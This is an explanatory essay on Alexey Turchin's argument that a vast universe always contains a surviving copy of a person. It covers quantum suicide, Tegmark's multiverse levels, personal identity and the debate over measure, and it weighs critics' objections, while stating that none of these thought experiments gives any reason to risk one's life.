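# Big world immortality: Alexey Turchin's argument that a vast universe always contains a surviving copy of you

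## From quantum immortality to a very large universe

Big world immortality is the claim that nobody ever experiences their own death, because the universe is large and varied enough that every person in every fatal situation has a copy who survives it. Its main defender is Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) says the claim requires that such copies exist and that a copy's survival counts as one's own, and he treats both conditions as uncertain. The idea grew out of quantum immortality, which reaches a similar conclusion from one interpretation of quantum mechanics.

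### The many-worlds interpretation

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which can combine several incompatible states, a combination called a superposition. Yet a person who measures a particle gets a single definite result. The older textbook account explains this by adding a rule that measurement makes the wavefunction collapse at random to one of the possibilities.

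In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping the extra rule. The cosmologist Max Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, reduces Everett's proposal to the single postulate that every isolated system evolves according to the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of motion in quantum theory. The universe as a whole is an isolated system, so the equation governs everything, including observers, and collapse never happens.

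Suppose an observer measures whether an atom's spin points up or down, and the atom starts in the superposition α|up⟩ + β|down⟩. The numbers α and β are the amplitudes of the two states. Applied to atom and observer together, the Schrödinger equation gives this result after the measurement:

α|up⟩|observer sees up⟩ + β|down⟩|observer sees down⟩

Both terms remain, so one observer has now seen "up" and another has seen "down". They remember the same moment just before the measurement, and each has seen one definite result. In this view, called the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Tegmark stresses that Everett did not postulate a special act of splitting. There is always a single wavefunction, and physicists use the way a system interacts with its surroundings to calculate when two of the terms have, for practical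 purposes, stopped affecting each other.

The *measure* of something is the share or weight of worlds in which it is the case. In quantum mechanics, it equals the squared size of the amplitude, and physicists ordinarily call this squared value the probability. Branches can therefore differ in weight. If the squared size of α is 0.9, the measurement yields two branches, but the "up" branch has a measure of 0.9 and the "down" branch only 0.1. Counting the branches would wrongly suggest that the two outcomes are equally likely.

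### The quantum suicide thought experiment

"Quantum suicide" is a thought experiment about how branching would look to someone whose life depended on it. Neither those who accept its conclusion nor those who reject it give any reason to risk one's life. Critics hold that death is just as likely as ever. Turchin, who takes the conclusion seriously, calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because an attempt would probably lead to injury and lasting suffering. He urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help.

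In the thought experiment, a quantum event has two outcomes of equal measure. One leaves the observer unharmed, and the other kills them before they can notice anything. If there is only one world, the observer has a one-half chance of surviving one such event and a 0.5ⁿ chance of surviving n of them, which is already below one in a thousand for n = 10. If many-worlds is right, some branch contains a living observer however large n is, and that observer remembers surviving every time. The other branches contain nobody who could notice anything different. The physicist Euan Squires therefore held, as O'Brien (2025) recounts in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, that the observer should always expect to survive. Quantum immortality extends this from the contrived case to every danger, so that, given many worlds, an observer always continues in some branch and never experiences death.

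Several people came up with the thought experiment independently. Turchin lists the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988), Bruno Marchal (1991) and Squires (1994), with Tegmark popularising it later. O'Brien notes that Squires's book first appeared in 1986, which would put him before the others. Everett may have preceded them all. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, reports that Everett believed in quantum immortality, possibly as early as 1957, but did not publicise it. The evidence is second-hand, and Peter Byrne, one of Everett's biographers, doubts that Everett held the view.

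Tegmark intended the thought experiment as a test between many-worlds and collapse. The main interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions for every ordinary experiment, and this was the only case he could think of in which these two would predict different things for the person involved. But a survivor could never convince anybody else, because in almost all branches the experimenter's colleagues would see the experimenter die.

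Physicists and philosophers who accept many-worlds disagree about whether quantum immortality follows from it. O'Brien calls the two camps immortalists and mortalists, placing Tegmark in the first and Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace in the second. Mallah regards the inference as a fallacy based on a misunderstanding of how probability works in a theory where every outcome occurs. Tegmark has since moved towards the mortalists, partly on the grounds that most real deaths involve a gradual loss of awareness rather than the abrupt one the thought experiment requires. Turchin thinks this difference does not matter, because even when dying is gradual, the possible futures eventually divide into those in which the person died and those in which the person lived.

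### Taking the quantum out

On 25 January 2016, Turchin posted "The map of quantum (big world) immortality" on the online forum LessWrong. Turchin wrote that there is "nothing quantum in quantum immortality", because it would work just as well in a non-quantum world large enough to contain copies of the observer.

In this argument, a *copy* of a person is any being in the same mental state as that person at a given moment, wherever it exists. Suppose a driver is approaching a blind bend. On a very distant planet, a second driver with the same memories, thoughts and view through the windscreen is approaching an identical-looking bend. Their experiences match until they round the bend, where a stalled lorry blocks the first driver's road but not the second's. A few seconds later, the first driver is dead and the second is driving on. The second driver's survival doesn't require quantum branching,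 because the two roads were different all along.

Neither driver could have worked out beforehand which of the two they were. Tegmark (2007) makes the general point in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* that if many people share your past and memories, you could not compute your own future even with complete knowledge of the cosmos. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty.

Turchin states the claim in terms of *observer-moments*. An observer-moment is the shortest unit of a person's experience and probably lasts a few tens of milliseconds. Hearing the click of a light switch is one observer-moment, and seeing the room lit up is a later one. Turchin writes O(I, t) for the observer-moment of person I at time t, and defines immortality as the condition that for any O(I, t) there exists at least one O(I, t+1), so that no observer-moment is the last. The definition doesn't specify where the next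 moment occurs or what physical process produces it, so the second driver's experience can count as the next moment, just as an experience in a quantum branch can. Whether this should comfort the first driver depends on what makes someone the same person, which is the harder half of the argument.

The supply of copies also has to be endless. In the discussion under the post, Turchin imagined a million copies, each with a 50% chance of dying every second. After twenty seconds about one remains, and having survived twenty rounds, it may well feel immortal. That feeling would soon prove wrong unless there were infinitely many copies or new ones appeared after every round.

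### Three ways to get a copy

The 2018 paper gathers all of this under the name multiverse immortality and divides it into three subtypes, according to what produces the copies.

Eternal return with a different ending relies on time. If the universe lasts forever and keeps rearranging the same material, a person's life will eventually recur, at least once exactly up to the moment of death and then with a different outcome. Turchin quotes the poet Heinrich Heine, who reasoned in the first half of the nineteenth century that time is infinite but the number of atoms, and so of their possible configurations, is finite, so every configuration must recur. The French socialist Louis Blanqui devoted a book to the idea in 1872, *L'Éternité par les astres* ("Eternity by the Stars"). Friedrich Nietzsche reached it in August 1881 and published it the following year in *The Gay Science*.

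Turchin complains that Nietzsche either missed or ignored an obvious consequence of recurrence, that some recurrences will diverge from the original at the moment of death and leave the person alive. This is a little unfair to Nietzsche, who held that everything returns in the same order and in every detail, including the same death. Turchin's argument requires a universe that also produces variations, which is a stronger assumption than recurrence alone. Some models in modern cosmology might provide one, such as Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok's cyclic universe, with its infinite series of Big Bangs.

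Big world immortality relies on copies of a person that exist elsewhere in space or in parallel worlds, so nobody has to wait for a recurrence. In a large enough universe, chance will assemble the same arrangement of matter more than once, and the resulting copies are in regions that have no causal contact with ours.

Quantum immortality differs from the other two because it relies on branching. The survivor in a quantum branch developed from the person who was in danger a moment before, whereas the second driver never had any connection to the first.

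Turchin adds that a person living through any of the three might notice no difference. Each would seem like an ordinary life that included an improbable escape.

### Tegmark's four levels

Turchin supports the claim that copies exist with Tegmark's classification, which sorts the parallel universes of physics into four levels of increasing variety.

| Level | What it contains | What differs from place to place |
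|---|---|---|
| I | Regions of our own space too distant for their light to have reached us | The initial arrangement of matter; the laws of physics are the same |
| II | Other "bubbles" of space left over from inflation, the rapid stretching of the early universe | Also the physical constants, the kinds of particle and the number of dimensions |
| III | The branches of the many-worlds interpretation | Nothing that Level II lacks |
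| IV | Other mathematical structures, on the assumption that whatever exists mathematically exists physically | The fundamental equations themselves |

The entry for Level III is the most relevant to Turchin's argument. Tegmark finds it ironic that physicists have argued most over many-worlds, since its branches add no new kind of world. If ordinary space is infinite and the matter in it started out at random, then everything that could have happened here did happen somewhere at Level I. A lucky escape that many-worlds would place in another branch therefore also happens far away in ordinary space.

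Tegmark estimates the distance to the nearest duplicate of our region of space by counting the possible arrangements of matter. He starts with a region the size of the observable universe, which has a radius of about 4 × 10²⁶ metres. At temperatures below a hundred million degrees, such a region has room for roughly 10^115 protons. Each of these slots is either full or empty, so there are about 2^(10^115) possible arrangements, and one would expect to search about that many regions before finding a duplicate of ours. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the distance to the duplicate is the cube root of that number, but taking a cube root makes hardly any difference to a number this large, and the result is around 10^(10^115) metres. A single person is much smaller, and Tegmark's crude figure for the distance to the nearest identical copy of a reader is 10^(10^29) metres, which Turchin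 repeats. The true distance is probably far less, because the estimate treats people as random arrangements of particles, whereas planets and evolution produce people much more often than chance would.

All this assumes that space is infinite and that matter fills it more or less evenly. Tegmark considers these assumptions close to standard in cosmology, because the microwave background radiation fits an infinite flat space and galaxy surveys show matter evening out on the largest scales. Astronomers have established only that space is bigger than the part they can see. Turchin is more guarded and describes the evidence as indirect, an extrapolation from the best current theories. He maintains that big world immortality still has firmer support than quantum immortality, since nobody can currently test the many-worlds interpretation.

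Measure becomes harder to handle at this scale. In a quantum measurement, the amplitudes fix the weight of each branch. With infinitely many copies scattered through space, counting them does not give a share. In the same way, there are as many multiples of eight as there are even numbers, although only every fourth even number is a multiple of eight. In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark describes a severe "measure problem" that physicists must solve before Levels II to IV can yield testable predictions. The debate over whether a survivor's shrinking measure should trouble anyone is therefore taking place without a settled way to define measure in such a universe.

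### Two earlier posts on LessWrong

Turchin was not the first on LessWrong to have such ideas. The 2016 post refers readers to *Shock Level 5*, an essay that other members were already linking to in May 2010. *Shock Level 5* defines a Big World as a cosmology in which every finite collection of atoms, including any person, occurs infinitely many times. Readers are asked to picture the multiverse as an endless sheet of paper, with a dot wherever some process matches what is happening in their brain at this instant, and then to fold the sheet until all the dots touch and glue them into one. In this picture, a person has no single location, and every possible continuation of the present moment really occurs. The author worries that decisions lose their point if every alternative comes true somewhere, but does not apply the idea to death. One commenter replied that if one copy in a trillion experiences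 some bizarre event, the chance of experiencing it is still one in a trillion.

Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, applied the idea to death in "Cryonics without freezers", published on 4 April 2012. Cryonics is freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. Its supporters typically hold that a brain rebuilt centuries from now would be the same person, because the pattern of the mind matters and the particular atoms do not. Alexander asked why, in that case, the freezer was necessary. If someone dies of a heart attack in their sleep, then somewhere in a Big World a person exactly like them, who had no heart attack, wakes up healthy the next morning. If waking up as the rebuilt brain counts as survival, it is hard to see why waking up as this person should not.

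That post already contains both parts of Turchin's argument, the claim that copies exist and the view of personal identity. The 2016 map added a table that pairs theories about the size of the universe with theories about personal identity and marks which combinations imply immortality.

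## The argument: copies exist, and a copy counts as survival

Turchin's definition of immortality requires every observer-moment O(I, t) to have at least one successor, O(I, t+1). In an appendix to the preprint of *Forever and Again*, Turchin explains that I is a fixed string of information identifying the person, and t is the reading of an inner clock. The definition contains what Turchin calls a hidden claim, that the existence of a next moment is enough for survival, and most objectors attack this claim.

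To show that a big world satisfies the definition, Turchin needs five premises:

1. Human minds are finite, so a mind can be in only a finite number of states.
2. The universe is large enough to contain further copies of any mind.
3. The universe is varied enough that, whatever the danger, some copy lives through it.
4. The distant copies actually exist, in the same sense as the people next door.
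5. A copy's survival counts as one's own.

Turchin treats the premise about identity, unlike the others, as a claim about decisions, namely that someone who learned that the copies exist should act as if immortal.

### Why a finite mind repeats

The brain has about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms by Turchin's count, and quantum theory allows a system of limited size and energy only a finite number of distinct states. He also cites an estimate that a person's conscious memories amount to about 2.5 GB. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ bits, which can be combined in about 10^(6 × 10^9) ways, and Turchin rounds this up to 10^(10^10) possible minds. A single moment contains much less information. If a thought is a sentence of twenty words drawn from the 1,000 most common, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible thoughts. These figures are very rough, and a mind may well consist of more than its memories, but the argument requires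 only that the number of possible minds be finite.

Suppose each region of space has some chance p, however small, of containing a particular mind, and that what happens in one region doesn't affect the others. The chance that n regions all lack that mind is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. In an infinite space the mind therefore occurs with probability 1. The same reasoning applies to the regions beyond its first occurrence, so it occurs infinitely often. Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin make this argument about the entire histories of regions in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. They grant that a history could occur only a finite number of times, but the probability of that is zero, like the probability of a fair coin landing heads forever.

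Tegmark estimates that the nearest identical copy of a whole person is 10^(10^29) metres away. Turchin's argument requires only a copy with the same mental state, which many different arrangements of atoms could presumably produce, so the nearest such copy is probably much closer.

In *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013) question whether histories must repeat. They point out that if space is continuous, as in classical physics, there are more possible histories than planets, even though both are infinite, so every planet could have its own history. Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin had avoided this problem in *Many worlds in one* by arguing from quantum theory that a region has only finitely many possible histories. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that this argument sets aside gravity, which allows the density of energy to grow without limit. They add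 that the number of possible histories may keep rising as the universe expands.

This is a serious gap in the case for exact duplicates of the Earth and its past. It weakens Turchin's argument less, because that argument only requires a second mind to be in the same state for a moment, whatever the history of its planet.

### Why infinite size is not enough

The decimal 0.101001000100001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, continues forever but never contains two ones in a row. An infinite universe could be similarly limited, for example if it held a single island of galaxies surrounded by endless empty space.

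Tegmark therefore assumes that space is *ergodic*, meaning that different regions of one universe show the same range of outcomes as many restarts of the universe would. For this he needs infinite space, matter that is evenly spread on large scales, and random density variations of the kind that the most popular models of inflation predict. Cosmologists have to extrapolate from the part of space that astronomers can see, where the density varies by about 1% between regions 10²⁵ metres in radius and by about one part in 100,000 at 10²⁷ metres.

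Turchin's argument also requires some of the copies to escape death, not merely to exist. He imagines a pilot whose spacecraft is falling into the Sun. Aliens might rescue her, or a passing black hole might drag the Sun away, but most likely, he suggests, she is dreaming. The diversity premise requires little here, because a copy has to share the pilot's experience but not her surroundings. Nobody needs to escape from the Sun if a sleeper somewhere has exactly her experience and then wakes up. Turchin considers this an advantage over quantum immortality, which would need some freak event to pull the falling pilot away. But the dream case relies heavily on the identity premise, since the pilot dies in the Sun and the person who wakes up is somebody else.

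The copies must also actually exist. Turchin mentions a view on which a thing is actual only in relation to what it is causally connected with. If that is right, regions we can never observe are not actual for us, and big world immortality fails. He answers that distant parts of our own space came from the same Big Bang as we did and might come into contact with us again. Future contact is doubtful, since Tegmark notes that such regions will stay apart forever if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and without it Turchin's answer rests only on the common origin.

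### Is space infinite?

Nobody knows whether space is infinite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Topology of the Universe* that measuring the curvature of space could not settle the question, contrary to widespread belief. Flat space can be finite if, for instance, it connects up like the screen of an old video game, where a ship that flies off the right-hand edge reappears on the left. Mathematicians have identified 18 possible overall shapes for flat space, one of which is the endless space of school geometry.

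If space connects up in this way over a short enough distance, the microwave background, the faint afterglow of the hot early universe, should contain pairs of circles with matching patterns. Searches have found none. According to Copi and colleagues, any closed route around the universe through our position must be longer than about 98.5% of the diameter of the sphere from which the afterglow reaches us. But in some flat spaces, routes that start elsewhere could be as little as a sixth as long as the shortest one through us, so the searches have excluded only some of the finite shapes.

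Turchin writes that nobody could prove the universe finite, so nobody could disprove multiverse immortality. The first claim is wrong, because the right set of matching circles in the cosmic microwave background could show that space is finite. Even if space is finite, the branches of the many-worlds interpretation might still exist.

Measuring curvature could settle whether space is infinite only if the curvature were positive, because a positively curved ("closed") space has to be finite. The Planck satellite's data, taken alone, once hinted at a closed universe, but more recent results lean towards negative curvature. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) combined distances to exploding stars with a large galaxy survey and found a mild preference for negative curvature, about two standard deviations from flat. The preference weakened when the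 analysis left out the nearer stars. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations, but it falls below two with a different treatment of the microwave data. Even firm evidence of negative curvature would not show that space is infinite, because negatively curved space can be finite too.

### Is a very large universe enough?

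Turchin maintains that the universe only has to be very large, not infinite, but elsewhere in the same paper he lists an infinite number of copies as a condition. His example of a million copies dying out in about twenty seconds supports the infinite condition. Much larger finite numbers, which he does not work through, only take longer to die out.

Suppose there are 10^100 copies of a person and half of them die each year. After n years the expected number of survivors is 10^100 / 2ⁿ, which falls to one when n = 100 × log₂10, so the last copy can expect to die after about 332 years. Starting with 10^200 copies only doubles this to 664 years. Turchin cites one estimate that space extends for 10^(10^(10^122)) megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years). At the same death rate, the copies in a space of that size would last for roughly 10^(10^122) years. That is still a finite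 time, and Turchin's definition of immortality does not allow a last moment.

A finite universe would be enough if the death rate fell fast enough. If the risk is one in two in the first year, one in four in the second, one in eight in the third and so on, about 29% of the copies never die. But then they survive because the risk falls, and the size of the universe has little to do with it.

With infinitely many copies and a constant death rate, the number of survivors never reaches zero, because half of an infinite number is still infinite. But each copy has zero chance of living forever, and if the copies can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the chance that any of them lives forever is also zero, so every copy eventually dies. The chain of observer-moments is endless only because it keeps moving from copies that die to copies that live, so the argument depends on whether a person can move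 in this way.

### The teleporter to Mars

Turchin addresses this question with the teleporter thought experiment, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth scans a traveller's body, destroys it and transmits the data to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. The replica remembers stepping into the machine and feels like the same person. On the *copy-friendly view*, having the same mental information is enough to be the same person, so the traveller has arrived on Mars. Turchin argues that anyone willing to use the teleporter should also accept distant copies as a form of survival.

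Some people object to teleporters because they think a person is a particular collection of atoms. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects that idea in *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity*, arguing that physics gives particles no individual identity, so there is no such thing as "the same atom". Others object that the replica is a second thing of the same kind. Philosophy Now's *From Here to There* holds that the replica is qualitatively identical to the traveller but numerically distinct, and that the traveller dies.

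Turchin's case also differs from Parfit's because nothing travels to the distant copy, which was there already. The teleporter's replica has its memories because the traveller had them, so if the traveller had learned Greek the day before, the replica would know Greek too. A distant copy that also knew Greek would know it only by coincidence. Parfit took the unusually permissive view that any cause could connect a person to a later self, but that view still requires a cause, which a coincidence does not provide. Someone could therefore be willing to use the teleporter and still reject big world immortality.

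The comparison can also count against the view that a person survives teleportation. In the online discussion *Teleportation physics question*, one participant distinguishes a type from its instances, such as several paper birds folded to the same pattern. Duplicates of a person in other universes would share a type, but we wouldn't ordinarily call them one person, so it is unclear why we should say the replica on Mars is the same person as the original. Turchin embraces the comparison with types. He observes that a virus survives the death of one particle because the others are functionally equivalent. That is true of the virus, but people who fear death are usually worried about the individual instance.

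### The causal-continuity objection

According to the *causal-continuity view*, a later person is me only if their mind grew causally out of mine. Turchin replies that brain activity almost stops under deep anaesthesia, yet it would be strange to say that the patient dies and somebody else wakes up. He also argues that continuity doesn't guarantee a single successor, since two later minds could both grow smoothly out of one earlier mind. If many-worlds is true, this happens all the time.

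The reply about anaesthesia works against the view that survival requires uninterrupted *experience*. It doesn't answer the causal version, because the patient's brain persists through the operation and preserves the memories. The reply about branching is sound, but it supports only quantum immortality, since a distant copy did not develop from the person in danger. *Quantum Immortality*, a November 2024 post by Miller and Turchin, describes this difference by calling quantum immortality path-dependent and big world immortality state-dependent.

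### Drift, forgetting and loops

The copy-friendly view has its own difficulties, because minds change. In the formal definition, I stays constant while t advances, but a person of eighty shares few mental details with the same person at eight. If a person can survive small changes, a long enough series of them leads from anybody to anybody else, but if not, nobody survives the small changes that every mind goes through in a day.

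The problem is especially serious because dying often involves memory loss. Turchin represents a person's memories by the digits 1234543210 and supposes that illness has reduced them to 123. In some possible future the person recovers all ten digits, and so, he argues, will seem to jump from the last moment of full memory to the first moment of recovery, much as we do overnight. But a different person, with the memories 1239999999, could also be reduced to 123. The copy-friendly view gives no reason why whoever is left with 123 should recover the first person's memories rather than the second's. Turchin partly concedes this, writing that if he forgot his surname and his age, his state of mind might match that of any child called Alexey, and the result would resemble reincarnation.

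Turchin argues that if John develops a deadly cancer at sixty, the John most likely to be alive at sixty-one is one who never fell ill. This John is only a near-copy of the patient, because he has no memory of the illness. Counting him as the same person requires a looser standard than exact sameness of information.

A chain that loops can satisfy the wording of the definition without amounting to much of a life. Turchin describes a dying mind that slips back to its state of a few seconds earlier, again and again. Each moment has a successor, as long as the inner clock resets too. A mind of fixed size has a finite number of states, so if it continues forever it must eventually repeat one, and its clock cannot count forever either. To avoid repetition, a mind would have to grow without limit. Turchin reserves the phrase "actual full immortality" for that case, which he imagines as becoming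 an AI whose memory keeps growing.

### Nine combinations

Turchin pairs each of three views of identity with each of three possible worlds and marks the combinations in which multiverse immortality would work. The third view, *open individualism*, holds that all sentient beings are fundamentally the same being.

| View of identity | Many-worlds interpretation | Big world (cosmological inflation) | Only the visible universe exists |
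|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-friendly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Causal continuity | Yes | No | No |
| Open individualism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row matters most for big world immortality. Someone who thinks survival requires causal continuity can accept quantum immortality but has to reject the big world version, however large the universe is.

Six of the nine cells are "yes", and Turchin remarks that multiverse immortality holds in two-thirds of the cases, while admitting that such numbers are arbitrary. Two-thirds would be a probability only if the nine combinations were equally likely and mutually exclusive, but many-worlds and a vast space could both be real. The count also depends on which views the table includes. Open individualism accounts for three of the six yeses, and Turchin sets it aside, since it denies that there is a separate person whose survival is in question. Without that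 row, three of the six remaining cells are "yes".

A proper estimate has to weight each cell of the table by its probability. Suppose someone is certain that space is infinite, gives many-worlds a 20% chance, and is 90% confident in causal continuity and 10% in the copy-friendly view. Their estimate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. Someone who is sure of both infinite space and the copy-friendly view gets 100%. Turchin doesn't do this calculation. He reasons that a rational person cannot be sure either way, so he adopts 0.5 as a working credence and uses it in his practical arguments.

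### An attempted experiment

In 2018 Turchin treated the teleporter as a decision problem with nothing left to measure, but he changed his approach in *The Quantum Mars Teleporter*, posted on LessWrong on 22 January 2025. The post describes a machine that always creates a perfect copy on Mars and then, depending on a quantum event, destroys the original with a probability of 0.999. If the copy is the same person as the original, Turchin argues, the traveller should expect to arrive on Mars about 99.9% of the time. If the copy is a different person, on his account, quantum immortality ensures that the traveller always finds themselves still on Earth, in the rare branch where the original survives. A traveller who stayed on Earth through many repetitions would therefore have strong evidence that copies are other people.

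Turchin acknowledges that the proposal assumes many-worlds and quantum immortality. He also offers a version without quantum mechanics, in which a machine makes a million copies of a person, who then checks whether they are the original. He suggests ordinary life may already provide some evidence. He expects future technology to produce digital copies of him, yet he finds himself a biological human in 2025, which he takes as a hint that such copies either won't be him or won't exist.

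One commenter complained that a thought experiment with no teleporter and no data is not empirical. Another objected that we already know the outcome: somebody remains on Earth in worlds with a total weight of 0.001, somebody arrives on Mars in worlds with a total weight of 1, and "that is all that actually happens". Turchin answered that this makes theories of identity meaningless, in which case the copy-friendly view wins by default. A third participant partly agreed with him, insisting that an outside description leaves out whether the traveller's stream of consciousness continues or ends.

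The objection about known outcomes is decisive. Both theories of identity predict the same people in the same places with the same memories, so no observation can favour either theory. Turchin runs into this problem when he writes that finding oneself on Mars would prove nothing, because a mere copy would find the same. If staying on Earth is strong evidence that copies are other people, then arriving on Mars must be some evidence that they are not. Turchin compares the case to a banknote left on a table, where taking it shows that someone is a thief but leaving it doesn't prove they are honest. Leaving it is still weak evidence of honesty, though.

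## Whether a shrinking share of survivors matters

Suppose the universe is as big as Turchin's argument requires, a copy's survival counts as one's own, and an accident kills all but one in a million of a person's copies. Commenters on LessWrong objected that a one-in-a-million share of survivors deserves the same concern that people already give to a one-in-a-million chance of survival. One pointed out that nobody plans for the furniture turning into a hungry tiger, even though this happens in some branch.

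### A population that halves

Mallah makes this objection about a big world as well as about quantum branching. He imagines a vast universe in which copies of one man, on a great many Earth-like planets, all play the same game of Russian roulette, and half of them die. He agrees that someone who vanished while an exact copy appeared elsewhere would have nothing to fear. But no new copies appear in the roulette game, so half as many of these people exist after it as before. Treating copies as interchangeable is therefore not enough to make the game harmless.

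Mallah then supposes that the injured men take several minutes to die. During those minutes, half the copies are unharmed and half are dying, and the game was obviously a terrible idea. The survivors gain nothing when the others die. They would be in the same physical state if the deaths had been instantaneous, so Mallah concludes that the final situation would be no better in that case.

In his view, believers in quantum immortality confuse measure with what he calls effective probability:

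effective probability of an outcome = measure of observers who see it / total measure of observers

Suppose 1,000 copies of a person each toss a coin, and 500 see heads. The effective probability of heads is 500/1,000, or one half. If tails is fatal, only the 500 who saw heads remain, and the effective probability becomes 500/500, or 1. It rises because the total number of copies falls while the number who saw heads stays the same.

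The philosopher Paul Tappenden has argued that people might value outcomes according to their measure in ordinary cases but not when death is at stake. Mallah answers that this would make sense only if deaths in some branches increased the amount of consciousness in the surviving ones, and that no physical influence between branches could cause such an increase.

Mallah admits that no set of desires is correct or incorrect. He suggests asking people whether they would rather relive the same moments or die. Anyone who would choose to relive them wants more consciousness, even when it brings no new experience. Mallah reports that every advocate of quantum suicide he discussed this with turned out to want more measure. This is informal evidence from the people he happened to argue with, and someone else could want something different.

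### Books and infinities

Turchin has compared a person to a book, which still exists as long as one copy does. Like his virus comparison, this shows only that the type survives, which Mallah doesn't deny.

Turchin also appeals to the measure problem, which prevents anyone from saying what someone's share is in an infinite universe. Mallah proposes using the density of copies, meaning the number in a given volume of space.

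If shares meant nothing, however, Turchin would lose his evidence that the universe is big. Bostrom (2002) explains why in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*. An evaporating black hole has a minute chance of emitting any object, including a brain that seems to remember reading a thermometer. With infinitely many black holes, every possible observation occurs somewhere. One theory of a big world might put the temperature of the microwave background at 2.7 kelvin and another at 3.1. Both imply that somebody will measure 2.7, so the fact that somebody did favours neither.

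Bostrom's solution is to start from the more specific fact that *we* measured 2.7 and to reason as if we were a random sample of all observers, a rule he calls the Self-Sampling Assumption. If the true value were 3.1, only a tiny fraction of observers, deluded or very oddly placed, would measure 2.7, so our measurement is strong evidence for the theory that the value is 2.7. Bostrom assumes a finite number of observers, so Turchin's puzzle about counting in the infinite case remains. But anyone who relies on telescopes to learn that space is vast is already weighting observers by their share. One can still use shares when forming beliefs and ignore them when deciding what to care about, as Turchin does in his more careful reply.

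### What a lottery ticket is worth

Turchin uses a lottery to separate two kinds of preference. Bob has a one-in-ten chance of winning $1,000, so his ticket is worth $100 on average. The average is the same if there are ten copies of Bob and one wins. Turchin then supposes that Bob sleeps through the draw and a friend kills him unless his ticket wins. Nine copies die, and the average winnings are still $100 across all ten copies but $1,000 among those who wake up. Turchin warns readers never to try this, because they would probably be seriously injured and win nothing.

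Turchin argues that which average matters depends on what Bob wants. If a mother took the bet because she needed the $1,000 for her child's treatment, the child would have neither the treatment nor a mother in nine worlds out of ten. Turchin calls values like hers "world-caring" and accepts that most human values are like this. Someone who cared only about their own experiences could ignore the worlds in which they have none.

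He associates the first attitude with causal decision theory and the second with evidential decision theory. This is doubtful, because neither theory determines what a person should value. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what it is evidence for, so a follower of either may think death very bad.

Mark William O'Brien defends the second attitude more fully in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Papineau had objected that people reasonably care about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their garden after they die. O'Brien agrees and restricts his claim to value that comes from personal experience. For that kind of value, he argues, we should leave futures without a survivor out of the calculation rather than count them as zero. Someone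 wondering what sort of home they could give a child likewise ignores the futures in which they have no child.

The comparison works for that question, but a person deciding *whether* to have a child, or whether to risk death, has to consider both kinds of future. O'Brien concedes that there may be no objective fact about who is right and appeals instead to psychology. He imagines humanity discovering that its fusion reactors have been destroying the world in almost every branch for twenty years. He expects that the people in the surviving branches would be terrified at first and then get used to it.

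Survivors probably would get used to it, but only survivors are left to do so. One LessWrong commenter imagined a pill that causes violent diarrhoea and also convinces whoever takes it that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who took the pill would approve of it, but that is no reason to take it.

### Does ordinary life shrink us too?

In November 2024 Turchin posted a different reply on LessWrong. He argued that if many-worlds is true, a person's measure falls by perhaps twenty orders of magnitude every second. Most of the resulting copies are so alike that they can count as one person. But someone who picks more or less at random among ten equally good jobs splits into ten people with different lives, each with about a tenth of the original measure. Nobody regards this as a loss, so Turchin concluded that caring about measure means caring about something unobservable.

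One commenter answered that microscopic splitting happens whatever anyone does, so it can't affect a decision. Another said there is no evidence that every microscopic event splits the world permanently, and that quantum computers depend on branches that can still interfere with one another.

Mallah had already given a better answer in 2009. Branching divides a person's measure without reducing the total. The ten people with ten jobs each have a tenth of the original measure, and all ten are alive. If nine die, the total falls to a tenth. Someone who cares about the total can therefore change jobs without regret and still have reason to avoid being killed.

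### Merging by forgetting

Turchin also argues that measure can grow. Suppose two women, both called Alice, have identical memories except that one remembers her first cup as green and the other remembers hers as yellow. If Alzheimer's disease makes both forget the cup, then on the copy-friendly view they become the same person, with twice the measure each had before.

Each forgotten bit of information therefore doubles a person's measure, and each round of a game with a 50% chance of death halves it. Forgetting 1,000 bits multiplies the measure by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, enough to offset 1,000 rounds. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, roughly the length of a long sentence. Since dying people usually lose far more than that, Turchin suggests that merging could make up for the decline. He thinks this works in a big world, where the copies are separate to begin with, but is less sure that it works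 for quantum branches.

The doubling is a simplification even on his own terms. If nine in ten of the otherwise identical Alices had a green cup, an Alice who forgets a green cup gains only about 11%, while one who forgets a yellow cup gains tenfold.

A more serious problem is that merging does not add any people. Two women existed before the illness and two exist after it, and if one then dies, one is left. Alice's measure rose only because the label "Alice" now covers more people, and anyone's measure can rise this way if the description is vague enough. A mind that had forgotten everything would match every other blank mind and so have an enormous measure, but that would be no comfort to the person whose memories were lost.

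Turchin admits that the reasoning has an absurd consequence. A person could hit their head with a stone and gain a larger share of the universe with every memory they lost. In an online discussion, he described a subtler trick that he called more absurd than quantum immortality. A patient with a rare fatal disease meditates until no trace of the diagnosis remains in their mind. The patient now matches vast numbers of healthy people, and on waking has only the average person's risk of being ill.

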